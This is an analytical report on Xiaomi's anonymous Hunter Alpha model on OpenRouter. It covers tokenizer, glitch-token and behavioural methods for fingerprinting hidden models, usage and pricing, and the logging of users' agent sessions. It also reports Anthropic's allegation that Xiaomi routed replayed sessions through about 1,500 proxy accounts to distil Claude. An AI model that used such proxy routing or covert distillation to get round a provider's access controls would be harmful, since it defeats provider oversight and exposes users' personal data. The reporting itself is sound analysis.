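A language model has no record of its own origin, so it generates answers about it from patterns in its training data and the operator's instructions in its system prompt. All three facts in Hunter Alpha's reply were on its OpenRouter page. The codename is unlikely to have come from ordinary training data, so Xiaomi probably supplied it, either in a system prompt or late in training. A company can use the same methods to give a model a false nationality or tell it not to name its maker.

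In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) rejected a question of this kind, "What is your model version?", as a test because a system prompt can easily change the answer and the same model can answer differently on different gateways.

The matching cutoff dates were somewhat more informative, but they also came from the two chatbots' statements about themselves. A better test would be to ask the model about dated events and see where its knowledge ends. Lin and colleagues did this with 15 questions on major events between 2021 and 2025, with web search turned off. Even a confirmed cutoff of May 2025 would have been weak evidence that the model was DeepSeek's, since several companies could have stopped collecting data at about the same time.

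### The doubts before the disclosure

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI benchmark tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was "likely not DeepSeek V4". Baptista reports that Ozkul based this on differences from DeepSeek's existing systems in "token-related behaviour and architectural patterns", but doesn't include any figures or prompts, or name the models Ozkul compared. Ozkul does not appear to have published the analysis, so we can't tell exactly what he measured. "Token-related behaviour" probably refers to how the model split text into tokens. "Architectural patterns" is harder to interpret, because an outside user can't see a model's architecture and has to infer it from its behaviour.

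Later articles made this look like wider testing. StratNews Global's *Is This Mystery AI DeepSeek’s Next Move?*, a rewrite of the Reuters story, attributes the doubts to "independent testers", and Jungco (2026), in *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, attributes them to "some experts". Judging by the Reuters report, both phrases can only refer to Ozkul.

Ozkul was right, but his evidence could support little more than the "likely" he used. DeepSeek might have changed its tokenizer or architecture for V4, and a real V4 would then also have differed from the older models.

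Other doubts concerned quality. According to Intelligibberish, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, tried Hunter Alpha on 12 March and found it "only okay" on his usual challenges, including drawing a unicorn in code. Intelligibberish also says unnamed testers noticed heavier censorship and weaker mathematics than in earlier DeepSeek models. These observations made it less likely that Hunter Alpha was a flagship DeepSeek release, but an unfinished DeepSeek model could have had the same faults.

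AlgeriaTech goes further and describes users analysing the model's tokenizer and response times, again without naming anyone. It is not a reliable source on the episode, because it reports nearly five times as many completion tokens as prompt tokens, while OpenRouter's own listing showed mostly prompt tokens.

### How to identify an anonymous model

The simplest method uses the token counts that an API returns with each answer. Companies tend to keep the same tokenizer for a long time, so these counts can point to a model's maker. The tester sends a short prompt, such as "Hello", and notes the prompt's token count. The count includes any hidden system prompt, so it means little by itself. The tester then adds a word and sends the prompt again. If the count rises from 2,014 to 2,018, the extra word takes four tokens. Many open models come with a public tokenizer, so the tester can run the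 same word through each one and look for a match.

davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, applied this method to an earlier anonymous model in February. He tried 17 strings and compared the results with four known tokenizers. Some of the strings were special tokens, markers that a developer builds into its own tokenizer to separate parts of a conversation. The right tokenizer counts such a marker as a single token, while others break it into pieces.

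| Text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Two GLM markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Exact matches out of 17 | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The total score is less informative than it looks, because six of the strings gave the same count in all four tokenizers. Most of the useful evidence came from the number and the special tokens, which pointed clearly to GLM, Zhipu's model family. davedean suggested that the emoji mismatch might come from a small update. He also noted that the method can identify a tokenizer family but not a specific model within it.

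The same test could have checked the DeepSeek theory within minutes. If DeepSeek's marker had registered as 11 tokens on Hunter Alpha, the model would almost certainly not have been using DeepSeek's existing tokenizer. Identifying Xiaomi would have been harder. Xiaomi had published an open model, as its *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* shows, but testers would first have had to think of including it in the comparison. A match can also mislead if one company has adopted another's tokenizer. Testers can disagree, too. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reported in August that tokenizer evidence for a new anonymous model had first pointed to Zhipu and then to a tokenizer from OpenAI.

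A second method looks for glitch tokens, strings that make a particular model behave strangely. These are often entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary that the model rarely saw in training, so it never learned how to handle them. The blog post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* catalogues examples from two DeepSeek models. The basic test, which Willison explains, is to ask the model to repeat a string and nothing else. Given " Nameeee", with a space in front, DeepSeek's models treated it as an emoji or a mathematical expression. If an anonymous model failed on the same strings in the same ways, that would be good evidence of a close relationship. Repeating them all correctly would be weaker evidence against one, since further training can remove a glitch. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Hunter Alpha.

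The third method compares behaviour over many prompts. Lin and colleagues built GateScope to check whether gateways supply the models they advertise. It sends 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and recent events, and requires each answer in a fixed format with separate reasoning steps. It then records features of each answer, such as whether the result is correct, the number and length of the steps, and whether the model used mathematical notation. The researchers put every question to 24 known models 12 times, collected 15,840 answers and trained a separate classifier to recognise each model.

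The classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968, where 1 would mean no missed models and no false matches. GateScope attributed 97% of the official service's answers to GPT-5, but on nine commercial gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. So even a model's advertised name on a gateway isn't always reliable.

GateScope was also tested on five models outside its collection, and it matched none of them to a known model. That is the correct result for a tool that detects substitutions, but it limits the tool's use on unreleased models. Two of the five were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and GateScope did not match either to the older Claude model it had on file. A real DeepSeek V4 might likewise have matched no earlier DeepSeek model. Behavioural tests could have shown that Hunter Alpha was not an existing model under a false name, but they probably couldn't have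 shown who made it.

### Did the rumour raise usage?

Baptista's report probably contributed to the growth in Hunter Alpha's usage, but the dates suggest that it wasn't the main cause. By the estimates above, daily usage roughly quadrupled between 12 March and the start of the following week. The report came out on 18 March, the day of the disclosure, when most of the growth had already happened.

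The rumour had been circulating among developers before that, and there is no good record of when it took hold. It could have drawn people to the model during the first weekend, when usage was rising fastest. The rise in usage could also have spread the rumour, because people had reason to speculate about an anonymous model climbing a public chart. Comparing dated posts with OpenRouter's daily figures might help to show which happened, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

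Casual curiosity can't explain the volume. At about 750 tokens for a question and its answer, a million people asking ten separate questions each would have used 7.5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the trillion that Xiaomi reported. To affect the ranking, the rumour had to lead people to run agents on the model. It may well have done so, since developers choosing a model for OpenClaw would have had more reason to try a suspected DeepSeek release than an unknown one. But the model was also free and had a very long context window, and developers could see whether it completed their tasks.

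Hunter Alpha benefited somewhat from DeepSeek's reputation, though the effect on usage is impossible to measure. Xiaomi left its name off the listing but published specifications that people associated with V4. There is no evidence that it intended the confusion. The confusion persisted even after the model's origin was disclosed. In August, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter still referred to Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4 in its coverage of Ox Alpha.

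## Did the usage last once the model had a name and a price?

Usage kept growing after Xiaomi put its name on the model, but most of it disappeared when free access ended. MiMo-V2-Pro reached 4.79 trillion tokens a week around 1 April, nearly four times what Hunter Alpha had probably processed in its whole anonymous run. The free offer ended on 2 April, and in the week of 6 to 12 April the model processed only about 0.6 trillion tokens. Xiaomi returned to first place in July with a different, much cheaper model.

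### The price and the free fortnight

When Xiaomi released the model on 18 March, it charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for up to 256,000 tokens of context. Beyond that, both prices doubled, so a prompt that filled the million-token window cost about $2. Cached input cost a fifth of the normal price.

The 40-step agent task described earlier never exceeds 256,000 tokens in one request. At these prices it would cost about $2.30, or just under $0.60 with full use of the cache. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same task would cost about $7, or $1.20 with full use of the cache. Xiaomi's prices were low for a large model, but Hunter Alpha had been free.

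Many of Hunter Alpha's users did not have to pay straight away. Xiaomi offered a free week to people who used the model through OpenClaw, OpenCode, Kilo Code, Cline or Blackbox, although Blackbox was still testing its version when the offer began. Developers who called the model directly paid the normal price. Xiaomi (2026) later extended the offer to two weeks, ending at noon Beijing time on 2 April, citing its popularity and the model's first place in OpenRouter's daily, weekly and trending lists. The offer may have run 13 hours longer for OpenClaw users, because a notice on OpenRouter's page for MiMo-V2-Omni, *Xiaomi* (2026), gives the end as 5 p.m. UTC that day.

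Investors reacted well to the disclosure. Xiaomi's Hong Kong shares were up 5.8% at their highest point on 19 March, according to the Reuters report *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's*. Xiaomi also had other news. Dolphin Research, which analyses listed companies, discussed the MiMo models and an updated SU7 car in the same note.

### Did OpenRouter count the free traffic?

OpenRouter almost certainly counted OpenClaw's free traffic together with paid traffic. Xiaomi told OpenClaw users to get a key from OpenRouter and select "openrouter/xiaomi/mimo-v2-pro", the model's ordinary listing. OpenRouter ranks free versions separately, with a "(free)" label, but MiMo-V2-Pro's only entry in the top ten didn't have that label.

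It is less clear whether the other partners' free usage went through OpenRouter, because their users reached the model through gateways run by OpenCode, Kilo and Cline, which may have forwarded requests to OpenRouter or sent them straight to Xiaomi. OpenRouter's daily totals for applications suggest that at least some went through OpenRouter. Between about 30 March and about 6 April, Kilo Code's daily total fell from 312 billion tokens to 186 billion and Cline's from 126 billion to 52 billion, while the total for Claude Code, which was not part of the offer, rose from 125 billion to 223 billion. The later date was a public holiday in China and much of Europe, which may account for some of the decline, but a holiday is unlikely to have reduced usage of Kilo Code and Cline without also reducing usage of Claude Code.

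MiMo-V2-Pro's lead in late March isn't evidence of paid demand. OpenClaw had been Hunter Alpha's largest source of traffic, and its users could keep using the released model for free. Dolphin Research also thought the free offer had helped the model's ranking.

### The rise and fall, week by week

MiMo-V2-Pro led the weekly chart for 16 to 22 March, when the count included its test version. It stayed first the following week with 3.96 trillion tokens, about 17% of OpenRouter's total (Li, 2026, *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*). StepFun's free Step 3.5 Flash was second with 1.49 trillion.

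Four saved copies of OpenRouter's rankings cover the days before and after. They show weekly totals and percentage changes but no dates, so the dates below are estimates, based on comparing the copies with each other and with weekly figures whose dates are known. The last two April figures come from the news site Coinlive, which reports 1.15 trillion tokens for 13 to 19 April, a rise of 90% from about 0.6 trillion the week before.

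| Seven days | MiMo-V2-Pro tokens | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about 25 March | 3.28 trillion | 469 billion | OpenRouter |
| 23–29 March | 3.96 trillion | 566 billion | Li |
| To about 30 March | 4.39 trillion | 627 billion | OpenRouter |
| To about 1 April | 4.79 trillion | 684 billion | OpenRouter |
| To about 6 April | 1.76 trillion | 251 billion | OpenRouter |
| 6–12 April | 0.6 trillion | 86 billion | Calculated from Coinlive |
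| 13–19 April | 1.15 trillion | 164 billion | Coinlive |

Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) gives 4.65 trillion tokens on 1 April. That fits between the two highest snapshots, but the article is a poor source for the rest of the chart because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 2.18 trillion tokens, about twice OpenRouter's own figure.

MiMo-V2-Pro's weekly usage had fallen 60% by the early April snapshot, from 4.39 trillion tokens in the earlier snapshot to 1.76 trillion. The April snapshot shows "60%" without a plus or minus sign because the saved copies omit the sign for both rises and falls. Step 3.5 Flash has "13%" beside it after falling from 1.43 to 1.25 trillion, and MiniMax M2.5 has "29%" after rising from 768 to 987 billion.

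The decline was also more sudden than the weekly totals show. The week to 6 April included 31 March and 1 April, when the model was free for OpenClaw users. If those two days matched the average of the week before, they contributed almost 1.4 trillion of the 1.76 trillion tokens. That leaves about 80 billion a day from 2 to 6 April, close to the average for the following week. Daily usage seems to have dropped by nearly 90% within a day or so of the offer ending.

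### Price or competition?

The timing suggests that the price was the reason, but Alibaba released a free competitor, Qwen3.6 Plus, on 2 April, the same day MiMo-V2-Pro stopped being free. Qwen3.6 Plus also had a million-token context window. It took first place almost immediately, with 4.6 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April, according to CCPIT, and 6.27 trillion in OpenRouter's snapshot a day or so later.

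The end of free access was very probably the main reason people left MiMo-V2-Pro, and Qwen3.6 Plus gave them an alternative. If Qwen3.6 Plus had caused the fall by itself, other models should have lost a large share of their usage too. In the same week Step 3.5 Flash, which stayed free, lost 13%, MiniMax M2.7 lost 11% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 2%. An earlier free version, Qwen3.6 Plus Preview, had also reached 1.64 trillion tokens by about 1 April without stopping MiMo-V2-Pro from setting its own record.

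Qwen3.6 Plus may also have kept some users away for a while. By the week of 13 to 19 April it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top nine, and MiMo-V2-Pro's usage nearly doubled. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026) lists Qwen3.6 Plus at $0.325 per million input tokens and $1.95 per million output tokens by late April. The exact day its free access ended is unclear, but its usage had fallen by at least 79% in two weeks, much like MiMo-V2-Pro's.

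The name had no comparable effect. Hunter Alpha averaged an estimated 275 to 300 billion tokens a day in its last days, and MiMo-V2-Pro averaged more than twice that by the end of March. Xiaomi's brand evidently didn't drive users away. Whether it attracted any is less clear, because Xiaomi had also improved the model, promoted it with its partners and benefited from OpenClaw's growth.

### How much paid usage remained

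In mid-April, MiMo-V2-Pro was still the fourth most-used model on OpenRouter. It processed 164 billion tokens a day, a little over half of Hunter Alpha's final rate, and no known free offer explains that usage. Some developers who had tried the model for free were apparently willing to pay for it, although the figures don't show whether the paying users had also used the free version.

OpenRouter's figures probably understate the paid usage that Xiaomi kept, because they exclude usage through subscriptions bought from Xiaomi. On 3 April the company started selling monthly subscriptions for use in OpenClaw, Kilo Code, Cline and other tools, according to CnTechPost's *Xiaomi's MiMo AI model hits 1 trillion daily token milestone* (2026). Prices ranged from about $5 to $100, and Xiaomi estimated that the cheapest plan would cover about 120 medium-to-complex tasks a month, or roughly four cents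 per task. This gave agent users who wanted to stay with the model a good reason to subscribe instead of paying per token through OpenRouter.

The milestone in CnTechPost's headline is less informative about paying customers. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, announced that MiMo had passed 1 trillion tokens in a day for the first time on 2 April. That exceeds MiMo-V2-Pro's average on OpenRouter at its peak, so either the total includes other channels or other MiMo models, or the day was exceptionally busy. But 2 April was the last day of free access, which ended for OpenClaw users at 1 a.m. on 3 April, Beijing time, if OpenRouter's notice is right. A figure from a week later would have been a better test of paid use.

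Estimates of spending have the same problem. CodeSOTA multiplies each company's tokens by list prices, and estimates that Xiaomi accounted for 9% of spending on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-April. Its 9.9 trillion tokens would have cost about $14.6 million at an average of $1.47 per million. Customers must have spent far less than that, because MiMo-V2-Pro processed roughly 8.1 trillion tokens in the fortnight to 1 April, when most of its users probably paid nothing.

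### MiMo-V2.5 and the return to first place

MiMo-V2-Pro was Xiaomi's main model only briefly. On 23 April, five weeks after the model's release, Xiaomi launched a public beta of the MiMo-V2.5 series, according to a stock exchange filing by Xiaomi (2026). By late May, OpenRouter (2026) showed 32.6 billion tokens a week for MiMo-V2-Pro, less than 1% of its peak. Its price was still $1 and $3.

The new series did much better. On 27 July, Xiaomi executive Xu Jieyun announced that MiMo-V2.5 led OpenRouter's weekly and monthly charts, according to *小米MiMo-V2.5登顶OpenRouter全球双榜* (钟, 2026). Its weekly usage had grown from 1.46 trillion tokens in May to 10.46 trillion, and no other model passed 10 trillion that week. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026), citing OpenRouter, also put it first. By 26 August it had slipped to third, with about 9.9 trillion tokens a week, according to Amplifying (2026),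 a site that tracks coding agents.

The July total is more than twice MiMo-V2-Pro's record, but OpenRouter had also grown. It handled 22.7 trillion tokens in the last full week of March and reported more than 10 trillion a day in August. If July's volume was close to August's, MiMo-V2.5 had about 15% of the traffic at its peak, slightly less than MiMo-V2-Pro's 17% in that March week. 钟 also cautions that high usage does not automatically bring in revenue.

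Little of this growth can be credited to Hunter Alpha. The series included a direct successor to MiMo-V2-Pro, called MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but the cheaper MiMo-V2.5 led the charts in July. MiMo-V2.5 has more in common with Healer Alpha, Xiaomi's less popular anonymous model, in that it handles images and video as well as text, and OpenRouter compares it with MiMo-V2-Omni, the released version of Healer Alpha.

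Price is a more likely cause. A post listed on Backlist links to a Xiaomi technical blog about the optimisations behind price cuts for the V2.5 series. The date and size of the cuts are uncertain, but Xiaomi said that the V2.6 series kept its predecessor's prices. Amplifying lists MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which replaced MiMo-V2.5, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. MiMo-V2.5 therefore probably ended up costing about a seventh as much as MiMo-V2-Pro for input and less than a tenth as much for output.

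The anonymous week may have helped MiMo-V2.5 get started. In May, MiMo-V2.5 processed 1.46 trillion tokens a week, not much more than MiMo-V2-Pro had in mid-April, which is consistent with existing customers moving to the new model. The sevenfold growth came months later, with another model at a much lower price.

### MiMo-V2.6 at the end of the year

Xiaomi retired MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 21 October, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). From 14 October, Xiaomi automatically sent requests for the old models to MiMo-V2.6-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The new models' early usage therefore includes requests from many V2.5 customers who did not choose to switch.

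In late November, OpenRouter listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro at about $0.33 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash at $0.10 and $0.28. It no longer showed a price for MiMo-V2-Pro, which suggests that no provider still offered the model there.

The overall rank of the V2.6 models in December is uncertain, but OpenClaw users, who had made Hunter Alpha popular, made little use of them. OpenRouter's page *OpenClaw* lists the application's ten most-used models over a month in late 2026. StepFun's Step 5 Preview is first, and none of the ten is from Xiaomi. The tenth model processed 125 billion tokens that month. In March, OpenClaw users had apparently sent more than five times as many tokens through Hunter Alpha in about a week.

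## What did Xiaomi gain from the anonymous week, and what did users give up?

Xiaomi gained a large record of how people use agents, and users supplied it without knowing who was collecting it. Hunter Alpha's page didn't identify the provider, but it carried a notice that "All prompts and completions for this model are logged by the provider" and that the provider might use them to improve the model. The notice was already in the copy of OpenRouter's listing from 13 March, so most people who tried the model that week could have read it.

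In return, users got a lot of free computation. At the prices Xiaomi introduced on 18 March, a trillion tokens with Hunter Alpha's early mix of prompts and completions would have cost about $1.1 million, or less than half that if most of the repeated text had come from the cache.

At least one user also collected and shared training data from the model. *Hunter-Alpha-xhigh-300000x* (ianncity, 2026) contains 308,000 examples of Hunter Alpha's reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming, gathered in 50 to 60 hours. An account limited to 1,000 free requests a day could have made only a few thousand requests in that time, so either OpenRouter's usual cap did not apply to Hunter Alpha or the user had many accounts. Without a cap, fewer heavy users than the 4,800 estimated earlier could have put the model in first place.

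### What an agent's logs contain

An agent's log contains much more than the questions and answers in an ordinary chat log. When someone ran Hunter Alpha in OpenClaw, a single prompt could include their standing instructions, messages from connected apps, the text of any file the agent had opened, command output and error messages. The completions contained the model's tool requests and replies.

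Agents resend their history, so the last prompt of a session often contains nearly the whole session, and much of the trillion tokens was repetition. If all of Hunter Alpha's traffic had followed the pattern of the 40-step example above, Xiaomi would have received about 45 billion tokens of distinct text from roughly 440,000 tasks. This is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate because real sessions vary so much, but paying people to produce even a tenth as many sessions would be slow and expensive.

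### Why the logs are useful

The simplest use is debugging. An engineer can find the step where the model sent a malformed tool request, repeated itself or lost track of an instruction from much earlier in the session. The engineer can then send the same prompt to a newer build to see whether the fault is gone. Users also combine tools, languages and files in ways that a company's testers would not think of.

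Training takes more work. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. Logs provide realistic requests, but the answers came from Hunter Alpha, and some were presumably bad. Before training on the logs, a developer has to remove the bad answers, have people correct them, or replace them with better ones from a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning requires a great many tasks. The model attempts each one many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026) describes the MiMo-V2.6 training run that Xiaomi streamed publicly in September. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and 2 billion tokens, or 80,000 tokens per attempt. After 12 steps, the Pro version had made about 301,000 attempts at a cost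 of roughly $806,000.

A developer can use a log to design such tasks, but the log is not a complete task. The model needs files and working tools for each new attempt, and the grader needs a way to check whether the attempt succeeded. A log includes only what the agent saw, so the developer has to rebuild the rest. There is no public evidence that Xiaomi used Hunter Alpha's logs in the September run.

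### What Xiaomi says it improved

Xiaomi attributes MiMo-V2-Pro's better long-context handling and agent stability to "a week of continuous iteration and optimization". It does not say that it trained on the logs. It gives no before-and-after figures, and nobody else appears to have published any.

The benchmark scores in the announcement can't fill that gap. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2-Pro scored 61.5 on ClawEval, which tests models in OpenClaw, and that MiMo-V2-Flash scored 48.1. But MiMo-V2-Flash is an older and much smaller model, so most of the difference didn't come from the anonymous week. A score for Hunter Alpha on the same test would have been far more informative.

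A week is long enough to change a model of this size. Xiaomi finished the reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro in under six days, for $2.62 million, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Decoder. Xiaomi is less likely to have collected logs, cleaned them, turned them into training material and trained on them within the same week. Some of the improvement may have come from bug fixes, or from training already planned before 11 March. The logs were probably more useful for later models than for MiMo-V2-Pro.

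Luo Fuli does not appear to have explained publicly why Xiaomi withheld its name. Her "quiet ambush" post is about the speed of the shift to agents. At a March panel, she praised OpenClaw for raising the minimum and maximum of what a model can do, according to 每日经济新闻's *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*. That helps explain why Xiaomi wanted OpenClaw's users, but those users could have tested a model with Xiaomi's name on it.

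A remark about open-sourcing may be a better clue to the motive. According to VentureBeat, Luo told followers on X that Xiaomi would openly release a version of the new models "when the models are stable enough to deserve it". If the team still doubted their stability on launch day, it had more reason to doubt it a week earlier, and Xiaomi might not have wanted its brand on an unfinished product, though this is only a guess.

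### What users could not find out

Without a company name, users had no privacy policy to read and nobody to ask to delete their data. They couldn't tell which country's law would apply to that data. The chatbot had described itself as Chinese, but users couldn't verify that. Those who believed the DeepSeek rumour had the wrong company, though DeepSeek is also Chinese. A business with a list of approved suppliers couldn't check whether Hunter Alpha's developer was on it.

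After the disclosure, users knew who had their prompts, but Xiaomi's announcement does not mention the logs, how long the company would keep them or whether anyone could have them removed.

Users also had no safety evaluation from a named company and no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Xiaomi does publish safety evaluations. Its *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report* covers 500 test scenarios and compares a MiMo model with two unnamed competitors, examining whether the models refuse harmful requests without also refusing reasonable ones.

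Even that report would have left out some of what OpenClaw's users need to know about a model they use as an agent, such as how often it deletes the wrong file or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

### OpenRouter's policy and controls

OpenRouter itself does not store prompts or responses by default, except for content that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Customers can choose to keep private logs for debugging, which OpenRouter says it does not access. They can also let OpenRouter use their data to improve its product in exchange for a 1% discount.

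But these rules cover only what OpenRouter keeps. The company that runs a model also receives the prompts, and in Hunter Alpha's case it kept all of them. OpenRouter gives customers a 1% discount for the use of their data, while Hunter Alpha was free to use. Xiaomi also got publicity and a large-scale test of its model, so the free access was not simply a payment for data.

OpenRouter also lets customers restrict which models and providers they use, or require zero data retention, meaning that providers must not keep their prompts. Its descriptions of these settings date from later in 2026. If the same settings were available in March, a company could have used them to stop employees from sending data to Hunter Alpha by mistake. But anyone who wanted to use the model had to accept logging, because no other provider offered it without logging.

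### Was the notice enough?

Xiaomi can be defended on the grounds that the notice was visible, the model was free and users had hundreds of others to choose from. Most users were probably developers or hobbyists who had set up an agent themselves and could understand what logging meant. This defence is convincing for somebody testing Hunter Alpha on a hobby project.

That argument is much less convincing for people whose data passed through someone else's agent. When an OpenClaw user asks the agent to summarise a week of email, the framework puts the messages into the prompt, and the provider logs them. The people who wrote those messages never saw the notice and probably had never heard of Hunter Alpha. They had no choice about the logging and did not benefit from the model being free. The same applies to colleagues whose code or customers whose records were sent to the model, and to the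 users of any app that a developer had connected to it.

Users' consent was also less informed than it looks. An agent selects which files to open as it works, so its user can't know in advance what it will send. In its notice for an earlier stealth model, Nvidia asked users not to upload personal or confidential information, but Hunter Alpha's notice had no such warning. Most readers would also take "improve the model" to mean training or testing inside the company, not passing their conversations to a competitor's model, which Anthropic later accused Xiaomi of doing.

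### Anthropic's accusation

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers, including Xiaomi, of "illicit distillation" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on misuse of its Claude models. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, large-scale effort to copy a model's abilities without permission. It had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

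Xiaomi allegedly saved conversations and coding sessions between users and its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Many of the sessions came from OpenClaw and OpenCode. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April. They were sent through more than 1,500 accounts on proxy services, which hide where requests come from. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

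In a replay, Xiaomi might take a saved session up to the point where the MiMo model chose its next action and send that history to Claude. Claude's choice would then become the target answer for supervised fine-tuning. This would get around the main weakness of the logs, which is that their answers are only as good as the model that wrote them. Anthropic also alleges that Xiaomi used Claude to tidy up long conversations and write new examples of both sides of a conversation. It further alleges that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts and to grade answers, which would provide the environments and grader that reinforcement learning needs.

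Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly answering some of their customers' requests with Claude, but it found no sign that Xiaomi did this. It also attributes far more activity to several of the other companies than to Xiaomi, including over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July.

The 400,000 replayed requests are also few compared with Xiaomi's own traffic. At OpenClaw's later average of 58,000 tokens per request, MiMo-V2-Pro's two free weeks would have produced about 140 million requests on OpenRouter, and the replays would equal about 0.3% of that. But Anthropic says the replayed requests contained names, contact information and corporate data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached the models through "third-party model routing services", a description that fits OpenRouter, although Anthropic does not name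 it. Anthropic had no indication that the data of people in the United States was exposed.

Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence. It can see the requests that reach Claude and the accounts behind them, so it is in a good position to notice replayed MiMo sessions. But it has not published the requests or the evidence linking the accounts to Xiaomi, and it competes with the companies it accuses. News reports such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* and one from ThePrint repeat the accusation without adding independent evidence.

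Anthropic is more cautious about Xiaomi's motive, suggesting that Xiaomi "may have" offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free, and then extended the offer, to collect sessions for distillation. Its evidence is that most of the replays began just as the free period was ending. That timing is consistent with Xiaomi gathering sessions first and using them afterwards, but it doesn't establish why Xiaomi made the offer. A free trial is also an ordinary way to promote a new model, and MiMo-V2-Pro was competing with free models from StepFun and Alibaba.

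### Does any of it concern Hunter Alpha?

Anthropic connects the campaign to the free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro, which began on the day Xiaomi revealed its name, and does not mention Hunter Alpha. If that connection is right, many of the affected users knew they were dealing with Xiaomi, and the alleged misuse did not depend on anonymity.

Hunter Alpha's logs may have been among the replayed sessions, but there is no direct evidence of it. Hunter Alpha was an early build of one of the "MiMo models" in the accusation. If the 20 days were consecutive and included parts of both March and April, they started between 13 and 31 March, so the first replays could have overlapped with the anonymous week. Xiaomi could also have replayed the sessions later, since a conversation it logged on 15 March would have been just as usable on 3 April. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing when the original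 sessions took place, if the transcripts include those dates.

It is also unclear which Xiaomi models benefited, because Anthropic mentions only "future models". The earliest candidates are the MiMo-V2.5 models of late April. The Decoder's headline, as ClawBeat reproduces it, connects Claude's help to the later MiMo-V2.6. Anthropic's report does not, and Xiaomi was still training MiMo-V2.6 a week after the report was published. ClawBeat also puts "illegal distillation" in quotation marks, but Anthropic's word is "illicit", and no court is known to have ruled on the matter.

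Xiaomi has made no known public reply. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports the accusation alongside a denial from China's commerce ministry, but the ministry was answering the US government and made its statement on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the US charges groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry was responding to the complaint about copying and did not address whether Xiaomi had any right to send its users' conversations to Anthropic.

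## How does it compare with other anonymous launches?

Hunter Alpha followed a routine that OpenRouter had set up almost a year earlier. By late August 2026, at least 19 models had appeared on OpenRouter under codenames. Where the dates are known, their makers usually identified themselves within two weeks. Hunter Alpha stands out for its usage and the details in its listing, but its anonymity was normal for OpenRouter.

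### How the practice began

OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) introduced Quasar Alpha on 3 April 2025 as the first foundation model that all OpenRouter users could try before public release. It was free, specialised in coding and had a context window of one million tokens. OpenRouter and the lab behind the model both logged every prompt. Optimus Alpha came a week later, and according to OpenRouter's *Optimus Alpha Preview* (2025), only the lab logged its prompts. On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified both as tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenRouter closed the free versions immediately and, to avoid unexpected bills, did not redirect requests to the paid model.

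OpenAI had approached OpenRouter with the offer, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). OpenRouter's staff had about a day to hide the clues. They changed the format of error messages and the IDs attached to replies, but expected skilled users to work out the maker anyway, and some did. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* pointed out that the model's tool requests had IDs in OpenAI's format. Kilo also reported that Quasar Alpha had been first in programming usage on OpenRouter for several days in a row. An anonymous model had therefore led OpenRouter usage eleven months before Hunter Alpha, though only in one category.

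More anonymous launches followed in 2025. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) attributed Cypher Alpha to "Cypher Labs, a fictional provider", the only known case of an invented company. OpenRouter listed Horizon Alpha on 30 July (*Horizon Alpha*, 2025), and an improved version, Horizon Beta, soon replaced it. An OpenRouter employee later confirmed on Discord that Horizon Alpha was an "early checkpoint" from OpenAI's GPT-5 family (Liang, *Horizon Alpha Coding Evaluation*, 2025).

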